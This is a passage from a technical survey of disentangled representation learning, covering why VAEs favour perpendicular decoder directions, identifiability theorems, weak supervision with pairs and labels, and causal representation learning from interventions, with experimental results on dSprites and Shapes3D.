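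The preference disappears if the factors have equal variances. If the colour column in the example above also had length 3, the error would be 0.18 for every rotation. Rolínek and colleagues tested this with points from a square embedded in three dimensions. When the two sides were equal, a linear β-VAE returned arbitrarily rotated codes and had an average disentanglement score of 0.51. The score rose to 0.76 when one side was 1.2 times as long as the other, and to 0.98 when it was 1.5 times as long.

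Unequal variances are not enough to separate the true factors if those factors do not act in perpendicular directions. Suppose position $p$ and colour $c$ are independent standard Gaussians, and the data are $x_1 = p + c$ and $x_2 = c$. The principal components are proportional to $0.53p + 0.85c$ and $0.85p - 0.53c$. A linear VAE would find these two mixtures in every successful run.

### From approximation to theorem

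Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, asked which rotations a diagonal posterior rules out when the decoder is nonlinear. Suppose a model's exact posterior has independent coordinates. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, a rotation that mixes some of these coordinates leaves them independent only if they are Gaussian and have equal variances. If all the variances differ, only reordering and sign flips leave the objective unchanged. One alignment therefore scores better on the objective than the others, but it may not match the true factors.

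Kumar and Poole also derived an approximate formula for the best covariance of the posterior. If the pixels have independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, it is

$$\Sigma \approx \Big(I + \frac{1}{\beta} J^T J\Big)^{-1}.$$

The off-diagonal entries of $J^T J$ are the inner products of different columns of $J$, so a diagonal $\Sigma$ fits best when the columns are perpendicular. The formula is most accurate for small β, when the noise is small, and it neglects the decoder's curvature. In experiments with handwritten digits where the noise could be correlated within blocks of two or three latent variables, $J^T J$ developed similar blocks in many cases, as the formula predicts.

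Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, studied the limit in which the decoder adds almost no noise to its output. Let the variance of that noise be $1/\gamma^2$. They proved that as $\gamma$ grows, the best encoder's mean approaches the exact inverse of the decoder, and the objective approaches

$$\log p(x) - c(f, z),$$

where $c$ is Gresele and colleagues' contrast and $z$ is the code for $x$. The penalty comes from the mismatch between two Gaussians. The exact posterior has approximately the covariance $(\gamma^2 J^T J)^{-1}$, and the closest diagonal posterior has variances $1/(\gamma^2 \|J_j\|^2)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is the contrast. An ordinary VAE in this limit is therefore equivalent to a likelihood model with a built-in penalty on non-perpendicular columns.

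This explains how a VAE can distinguish models that the impossibility theorem treats as equivalent. In the earlier example of two uniform factors and a 30-degree rotation, the true model has a contrast of zero. The spurious solution, whose angle is about 52 degrees, has a contrast of $-\ln(\sin 52°) \approx 0.24$ at the same object, so the VAE should favour the true model. The two factors have equal variances, which would prevent a linear VAE from separating them, but a nonlinear decoder stretches them by different amounts at most points, which removes the ambiguity.

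The same penalty can favour the wrong factors. Suppose the position of the blurred, leaning oval from the previous section follows a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction. A code for horizontal and vertical position has a contrast of about 0.51, while a code for position along the oval's long and short axes has a contrast of zero and fits the data equally well. Training should therefore favour the second code, although most people would name horizontal and vertical position as the factors.

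The proof by Reizinger and colleagues assumes that the encoder can represent any function and that the code has as many dimensions as the observation. People don't use VAEs this way on images. A preference for perpendicular columns also doesn't guarantee recovering the factors, since Buchholz and colleagues proved only local identifiability for orthogonal maps in general.

Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, replaces the approximate formula for the covariance with an exact one. For a Gaussian posterior with unrestricted covariance, the best choice satisfies

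$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[J^T J - (x - g(z))^T H\Big],$$

where $g(z)$ is the decoder's output, $H$ contains its second derivatives and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the pixel noise. A diagonal posterior costs nothing only if the right-hand side is diagonal as well. But the formula averages over the noise and combines two terms, so the right-hand side can be diagonal without the columns being perpendicular at any particular point.

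Allen defines disentanglement through the distribution of noiseless decoder outputs, which must split into independent one-dimensional distributions, one for each latent variable. He proves that this happens exactly when the decoder meets two conditions:

1. The columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular.
2. The length of each column depends only on its own latent variable.

The condition on lengths excludes polar coordinates, where a small change of angle moves a point further if the radius is larger. It also prevents some ordinary factors, such as the position and size of a disc, from counting as separate. Moving a large disc changes more pixels than moving a small one, so the length of the column for position depends on size.

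If both the true mixing function and the learned decoder meet these conditions and produce the same distribution, Allen proves that the VAE recovers the independent components up to order and sign, apart from ties. The theorem assumes that training produces such a decoder, but diagonal posteriors only encourage this on average. Allen suggests this may be why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently. Kumar and Poole suggest that results may also differ between seeds because some runs stop at worse values of the objective.

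In this theory, a higher β widens the posterior, which spreads the pressure towards perpendicular columns over a larger region around each code but also makes images blurrier. In Allen's experiments on dSprites, disentanglement broadly increased with β when the posterior covariance was diagonal but showed no clear trend when it was full. Starting with a β of 1 and lowering it to 0.001 during training gave both good disentanglement and sharp reconstructions.

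### Removing the diagonal posterior

If the diagonal posterior is responsible, a VAE without it should disentangle less well. Rolínek and colleagues tested this by giving the encoder a full covariance matrix. On dSprites, the β-VAE's average score on a measure similar to MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to an ordinary autoencoder's 0.09. The decoder's columns also became almost as far from perpendicular as those of a random decoder.

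In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon and colleagues made a more drastic change by replacing the diagonal posterior of a β-VAE with a normalizing flow, which can represent complicated dependence between the coordinates. The table shows the mean and spread over ten seeds.

| Dataset | Score | Diagonal posterior | Flow posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DCI disentanglement | 0.188 ± 0.097 | 0.098 ± 0.031 |
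| dSprites | MIG | 0.107 ± 0.071 | 0.044 ± 0.019 |
| dSprites | FactorVAE score | 0.652 ± 0.102 | 0.602 ± 0.100 |
| Shapes3D | DCI disentanglement | 0.535 ± 0.303 | 0.184 ± 0.039 |
| Shapes3D | MIG | 0.228 ± 0.179 | 0.062 ± 0.022 |
| Shapes3D | FactorVAE score | 0.839 ± 0.101 | 0.714 ± 0.083 |

Chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the drop in DCI. If the spreads are standard deviations, the difference between the mean DCI scores is about 2.8 standard errors on dSprites and 3.6 on Shapes3D. The difference in FactorVAE score on dSprites is only about one standard error. The diagonal posterior also does not guarantee a good run. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's DCI score has a spread of 0.30 around a mean of 0.535, consistent with the large seed effects that Locatello and colleagues found.

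Simon and colleagues argue that the flow isolates the effect of orthogonality because it leaves the rest of the objective unchanged. The formula does stay the same, but its optimum may change in other ways. A more flexible posterior can alter how much information the code contains and how many coordinates it uses. A flow adds parameters, and estimating how far its distribution is from the prior normally requires random samples, which can make training noisier. The metrics also need a single vector for each image. For a diagonal Gaussian this is the mean, but a flow has no equally simple option, and the choice could affect the scores.

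These objections apply less to the full-covariance test, because the posterior is still Gaussian and the penalty for precision still has an exact formula. Its result is in the same direction, so the diagonal posterior probably causes much of the difference.

Simon and colleagues also trained VAEs on the artificial data from their flow experiments, which has six independent factors. Like VAEs, ordinary flows push the latent variables towards independence, but they have no diagonal posterior. The VAEs had an average DCI score of 0.48, well above ordinary flows but far below flows with the orthogonality penalty. The VAE's built-in bias is therefore weaker than a direct penalty.

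### Small changes to the images

*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) attributes disentanglement to the data rather than to the regularisation term. It argues that distances between images, as measured by the reconstruction loss, happen to correlate with the chosen factors. The full-covariance test counts against ruling out the regularisation term, because the codes were much worse even though the images were the same. But a preference for perpendicular directions can only help if the factors in the data act in such directions.

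The benchmarks often meet this requirement by design. In Shapes3D, changing the floor colour and changing the wall colour affect different pixels, so the two changes to the image are perpendicular. The floor and wall also usually cover different areas, which helps prevent ties.

Zietlow and colleagues tested how much VAEs depend on such properties by altering dSprites and Shapes3D without changing their factors:

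1. They trained β-VAEs with several seeds and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled model.
2. They trained a network to add a small pattern to each image, calculated from its true factors. The patterns made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
3. They trained new models on the altered images.

No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D. Random noise with the same limits served as a control. The table shows the average MIG over ten seeds.

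| Method | dSprites: original | altered | noise | Shapes3D: original | altered | noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, every VAE-based method lost more than half its score on the altered images, while random noise did little or no harm. The β-VAE's score fell almost to 0.06, the score of an ordinary autoencoder. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because random noise also lowered the scores there, and it lowered FactorVAE's score more than the designed patterns did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that noise can hide factors that change few pixels, such as orientation.

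PCL, which is not a VAE and learns from the order of observations in time, did about equally well on the original and altered images, so the factors could still be recovered using a different kind of assumption. SlowVAE also uses information about time, but its score fell, so it seems to rely partly on the same bias as the other VAEs. Retuning mostly failed to restore the scores. Some scores recovered at much higher penalty strengths, but only once the models began to drop necessary coordinates.

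Zietlow and colleagues designed the patterns to mislead VAEs, so we can't infer from the size of the drop how well VAEs would do on natural images. The researchers leave open whether real data have the structure that VAEs exploit.

A high score on dSprites or Shapes3D is therefore evidence that a VAE's bias suits that dataset. Although the model trains without labels, people chose the factors and drew the images in ways that suit the bias. The score gives little reason to expect success on other data unless their factors also act in nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers could check this before training by taking a small set of images in which one known factor changes at a time and measuring the angles between the resulting pixel changes.

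## How much side information is enough?

A sequence of images in which one known factor changes at a time contains more information than the same images in random order. With side information of this kind, researchers can prove that the factors are recoverable even if they don't restrict the geometry of the mixing function. The information can be as simple as a time stamp on each observation or as hard to obtain as the results of an experiment on every factor.

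### A variable that changes the factors' distributions

The most common approach in nonlinear ICA, according to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, uses an observed *auxiliary variable* $u$, such as a time, a class label or an experimental condition. The factors must be independent for each value of $u$,

$$p(z|u) = \prod_i p(z_i|u),$$

and their distributions must change with $u$ while the mixing function stays the same.

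Suppose position and colour are independent Gaussians with mean 0, and the data come from three recording sessions. The table shows the effect of rotating the code by 45 degrees.

| Session | Variance of position | Variance of colour | Variances after rotation | Covariance after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2.5 and 2.5 | −1.5 |

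Session A alone is consistent with any rotation of the coordinates. But the model must use one mixing function for all sessions, and the rotated coordinates are no longer independent in sessions B and C, which rules out the rotated code.

Only some kinds of change rule out the rotation. If both variances always rose together, from 1 to 4, the rotated coordinates would still be independent. They would also be independent if only the means changed. Moving the mean of position from 0 to 3, with all variances at 1, just shifts the means of the rotated coordinates to about 2.1 each. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* proves that Gaussian factors always have this problem when only their means change.

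Changing variances also defeat nonlinear mixing. Compare the density of the same observation $x$ in two sessions. The mixing function stretches space equally in both, so its contribution cancels:

$$\log \frac{p_B(x)}{p_A(x)} = \tfrac38 s_1^2 - \ln 2, \qquad \log \frac{p_C(x)}{p_A(x)} = \tfrac38 s_2^2 - \ln 2.$$

The left-hand sides depend only on the data, so the data determine the squares of position $s_1$ and colour $s_2$ whatever the mixing function is. In general, each ratio gives a weighted sum of the squares with unknown weights, and linear ICA can separate the squares.

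Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used this idea in the first general identifiability proof for nonlinear ICA. Their method, *time-contrastive learning*, needs nothing except a time series:

1. Cut the series into segments and label every data point with its segment.
2. Train a neural network to predict the segment from the data point, with a linear classifier as its last layer.
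3. Discard the classifier and apply linear ICA to the features in the last hidden layer.

The best possible classifier must compute the density ratios above, so its features contain the squares of the sources, up to a linear mixture. The theorem requires the variances of the $n$ sources to change independently enough across segments. In principle the signs can be recovered too, because the points where a source is zero divide the space of observations into two halves. Hyvärinen and Morioka concede that this may be very difficult in practice.

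The *identifiable VAE*, or iVAE, from *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* applies the same idea to a VAE by making the prior depend on $u$. If there are $n$ factors and $k$ parameters describe how each one's distribution changes, the theorem requires at least $nk + 1$ values of $u$, with changes that are linearly independent. Two Gaussian factors with changing variances need three values, as in the example, and ten whose means and variances both change need 21. The number grows with the number of factors because factors whose distributions never change can still be mixed with one another, as in the impossibility theorem. Under further smoothness conditions, only the order of the factors and a relabelling of each remain ambiguous.

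On artificial data with five sources and 40 segments, iVAE reached a mean correlation coefficient above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the sources. The researchers also applied iVAE to brain scans of the hippocampus to infer which regions influence which. Two of the inferred links were anatomically impossible as direct connections, but both could be indirect effects. Nobody knows the true sources in the brain data, so this comparison with anatomy checks only whether a conclusion drawn from the inferred sources is plausible. The researchers later withdrew their claim that the theorem extends to discrete observations because they found an error in the proof.

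Fewer values of $u$ can be enough when the mixing function has more structure. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two extra environments are enough if the mixing function comes from an acyclic causal model, regardless of the number of variables. But that result is meant for discovering causes among measured variables, and the pixels of an image don't cause one another.

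### Pairs of observations that share factors

In a video of a robot arm, some joint angles change from one frame to the next and others don't. Pairs of frames like these can help rule out a spurious solution. In the earlier example of a 30-degree rotation, two objects with position 0.5 and colours 0.5 and 0.9 had the mixed codes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.261, 0.866). Although the objects share a position, their codes have no coordinate in common. A model that must keep one coordinate fixed in every such pair could not use the mixed code.

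*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* turns this into a theorem. The second observation of each pair keeps a random subset of the $d$ factors and redraws the other $k$. The learner knows $k$, but not which factors changed. The theorem assumes that the factors are continuous, independent and identically distributed, and that the mixing function is smooth and invertible. It also assumes that, for every factor, two of the possible shared subsets have only that factor in common. Under these assumptions, any model that reproduces the distribution of pairs is disentangled.

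The overlap condition is stricter than it looks. Two subsets of size $d - k$ share at least $d - 2k$ factors, so with five factors at least two must change in every pair. As stated, the theorem doesn't cover pairs that differ in a single factor, which were the easiest case in the experiments. Intersecting more than two subsets would isolate each factor in that case, so the limitation probably comes from how the theorem is stated rather than from the underlying idea.

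In practice $k$ is usually unknown and varies. The paper's algorithm, Ada-GVAE, guesses the shared coordinates separately for each pair:

1. Encode both images, which gives two Gaussian distributions for every coordinate.
2. Measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of each coordinate.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence.
4. Treat every coordinate below the threshold as shared, and replace its two distributions with their average.
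5. Decode both images and train with the usual β-VAE objective.

With divergences of 0.1, 0.3, 6.1 and 0.2, the threshold is 3.1, so the model averages every coordinate except the third. Each averaged coordinate has one value for both images, so any difference between them has to be encoded in the third. The model's guess about which coordinates are shared is always right if the encoder is already disentangled. Early in training it isn't, and there is no proof that the procedure gets from there to the right answer.

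The adaptive models still worked well. The study trained 6,000 models on pairs of images from dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and real photographs from MPI3D. The adaptive models consistently had clearly higher DCI scores than 9,000 unsupervised models, and were competitive even with the best unsupervised runs picked using labels. Results were better when fewer factors changed between the images in a pair. The reconstruction loss on pairs was also a usable guide to which runs were good, so researchers could choose a model without labels, which had been difficult with the unsupervised methods.

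Labelling exactly which factor had changed usually improved scores further on MPI3D. But when several factors had changed and the label identified only one, scores fell, and Ada-GVAE did better without any such labels. Incomplete labels can therefore be worse than none if the method treats them as complete.

The main reservation is that the researchers built the pairs using the datasets' labels, so the shared factors were exactly equal, even in the photographs. Consecutive frames of a real video might differ slightly in almost every factor.

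### What weak supervision can and cannot guarantee

Shu and colleagues asked which kinds of information guarantee disentanglement for every possible generative model, so that a lucky bias in the learner can't take the credit. They studied three:

- **Restricted labelling:** labels for some factors but not others.
- **Match pairing:** pairs known to share a particular factor, such as photographs of different people wearing the same glasses.
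- **Rank pairing:** a judgement of which of two observations has more of some factor, such as size.

Each of them guarantees consistency but not restrictiveness for the factor concerned. For example, if the labels in the grid world give only the column $x$, the mixed code $(x,\ c - x \bmod 4)$ still fits the images and labels perfectly. Many researchers had assumed that labelling a factor was enough to disentangle it.

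Combining datasets can guarantee full disentanglement. If a code is consistent with two sets of factors, it is also consistent with their overlap, and the same rule holds for restrictiveness. For example, suppose that only shape and colour change in some pairs, and only colour and size change in others. Together, these pairs make the colour coordinate restricted to colour. Pairs or rankings for every factor are enough for the full guarantee. Shu and colleagues trained adversarial networks on such data and got consistently high MIG scores on several datasets.

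One of the six experiments on overlaps contradicted the prediction. This result was traced to a network that had failed to match the distribution of the data, which the theory requires it to do.

Match pairing requires knowing which factor a pair shares, whereas the theorem behind Ada-GVAE requires knowing only how many factors changed. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) had also used pairs labelled by the attribute that changed, and warned that in general a model is not guaranteed to disentangle all the factors.

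### A hundred labels

Labelling a few images may be easier than obtaining suitable pairs. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues trained more than 52,000 models on four standard datasets to test how much 100 or 1,000 labelled images help. A hundred images are 0.01% of dSprites and about 0.5% of Cars3D.

Researchers can use labels to choose among models trained without them. On dSprites, MIG and DCI computed from 100 labelled images ranked the models in much the same order as the full test scores did. SAP was less reliable with 100 images, partly because some factors, such as the car model in Cars3D, have too many values for a classifier to learn from so few examples.

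Labels can also be used in training. Locatello and colleagues added a term to the VAE objective that trains each of the first $d$ coordinates to predict a different factor on the labelled images. With 100 labels, a model trained this way did best in 70.5% of comparisons, each on a random dataset and metric. A network trained only on the labelled images did worse than either approach, so the unlabelled images helped.

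Poor labels were also enough. Locatello and colleagues separately tried sorting each factor into at most five bins, replacing 10% of values with random ones, and labelling only two factors. Training on the labels still beat using them to select a model in 64.8% of trials with binned labels and 67.5% with noisy ones. When only two factors were labelled, the approaches tied. They advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer precisely.

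No theorem guarantees that 100 labels are enough. The labels determine the code for 100 images, and the model's inductive bias has to extend the pattern to the rest. Someone also has to know what the factors are before labelling them, so this approach can't be used on data that people can't interpret.

### Interventions on factors that cause one another

Most of the results so far assume independent factors. If a robot arm presses a switch and a light comes on, the arm's position affects the light's brightness, so the two are not independent. The goal of *causal representation learning* is to recover such variables together with the graph of causes among them.

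Let $v_1$ be the position of the arm, and let the brightness be $v_2 = v_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean 0 that is independent of $v_1$. The rival code $(v_1,\ v_2 - v_1)$ has independent entries and fits ordinary data as well as the true code $(v_1,\ v_2)$, as in the earlier example of column and colour. It fits just as well when an experiment changes only the distribution of the noise.

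A *perfect intervention*, which removes the influence of a variable's causes, rules out the rival world. If someone sets the brightness at random, regardless of the arm, then $v_2$ no longer depends on $v_1$, but $v_2 - v_1$ now depends on $v_1$. In the rival world, the intervention would have made two unrelated variables depend on each other, which no perfect intervention can do. An *imperfect intervention* leaves some of the causes' influence in place and is generally not enough to recover every variable.

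In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of observations from before and after a random perfect intervention on a single variable. The interventions are unlabelled, but each variable must be the target in some pairs. They proved that the pairs determine the variables and the causal graph, up to the order of the variables and a relabelling of their values. On simulated images of a robot arm and connected lights, their model had a DCI score of 0.97, compared with 0.34 for a similar model that assumes independent factors. It worked for up to about ten variables, but worked less well when the lights could only be on or off.

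The pairs are hard to obtain because every random influence other than the intervention must stay the same. Brehmer and colleagues themselves call the setting "far from practical". Two other papers drop the pairing and use a separate dataset for each intervention.

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, use a dataset in which one variable is held constant. They first prove that, if the mixing function is a polynomial, a polynomial decoder recovers the variables up to a linear mixture and a shift. They then require one learned coordinate to be constant in that dataset. The coordinate is a weighted sum of the true variables, so the weights on the variables that still vary freely must be zero. One such dataset per variable is enough. With a more general mixing function, each variable needs many datasets with different constants, and the recovery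 is only approximate. Selecting existing images with one particular background colour also counts as such an intervention, which makes the method easier to apply.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, allow any smooth, reversible mixing function. They need two different perfect interventions on every variable, and must know which two datasets share a target, though not what the target is. The proof uses the same cancellation as time-contrastive learning. Everything but the target's distribution is the same in both datasets, so the ratio of their densities depends on that variable alone. If it is Gaussian with variance 1 and the interventions give it means of 0 and 2, the log ratio is $2v - 2$, which reveals $v$. A change in the mean is enough here because it affects only one variable.

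With only two causal variables, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, as long as the mechanisms don't match by an unlikely coincidence. In both cases only order and relabelling remain ambiguous, and neither affects a measure of how strongly one variable influences another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two or three variables.

Newer work asks for less, but usually gets less or assumes a linear mixing function:

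- **Number of interventions.** In work by Squires and colleagues that *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes, one perfect intervention per variable is enough for linear models and, in the worst case, necessary. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that if each intervention may affect several unknown variables, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. They also give guarantees for finite samples, and recover a mixing matrix.
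- **Imperfect interventions.** According to *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), imperfect interventions on several unknown variables leave each variable mixed with its causal ancestors, even with linear mixing. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers the whole graph from almost any sufficiently varied changes, but each variable may still be mixed with some of its direct causes.
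- **No interventions.** *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves identifiability from a single ordinary dataset when the latent variables are discrete and each affects only some of the observed ones.

A graph can be recoverable even when the variables in it are not. Strict disentanglement still requires perfect interventions or a strong assumption about the model.

### Costs, guarantees and tests on real data

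The table ranks the main kinds of information from easiest to hardest to obtain. The order is a rough judgement and depends on the field. For example, genetics laboratories already perform interventions in bulk.

| Information | Guarantee | Tests beyond rendered images |
|---|---|---|
| A time or context for every observation | all factors, if they are independent in each context and vary enough between contexts | brain scans, with no true factors for comparison |
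| Pairs that share unknown factors | all factors, if the sharing is exact and the number of changes is known | photographs of toys and of a robot arm, paired by means of labels |
| 100 to 1,000 labelled images | none | photographs of toys |
| Pairs that share a named factor, for every factor | all factors | photographs of toys |
| Perfect interventions on every variable | all variables and their causal graph | an optical experiment, in which the methods failed |

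Transitions with labelled actions belong near the cheap end for a robot that logs its own commands.

Side information that is harder to collect doesn't always give a stronger guarantee. A time stamp takes almost no effort to record and gives as strong a guarantee as a complete set of named pairs, but only if the factors are independent within each context, which nobody can check from the data alone. A hundred labels come with no guarantee, but they have worked reliably on the standard benchmarks. For someone who can name the factors, labels are the sensible thing to try first, because they can also be used to check the result.

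The evidence for causal methods is much weaker. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) describes a test on a light tunnel, an apparatus that passes light through polarising filters. The experimenters control the true factors and designed the system to match the core assumptions of the theory. None of the methods they tested recovered the factors consistently. Most also failed on a simple synthetic version, so messy real-world measurements are not the only cause.

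*CausalVerse* (2025) reports similar trouble in realistic simulations that don't always meet the methods' assumptions. Every causal method had an average mean correlation coefficient below 0.6, while a supervised network scored 0.99. One contrastive method's code contained almost all the information about the factors, predicting them with an $R^2$ of 0.97, but still mixed them together, so the method scored only 0.43.
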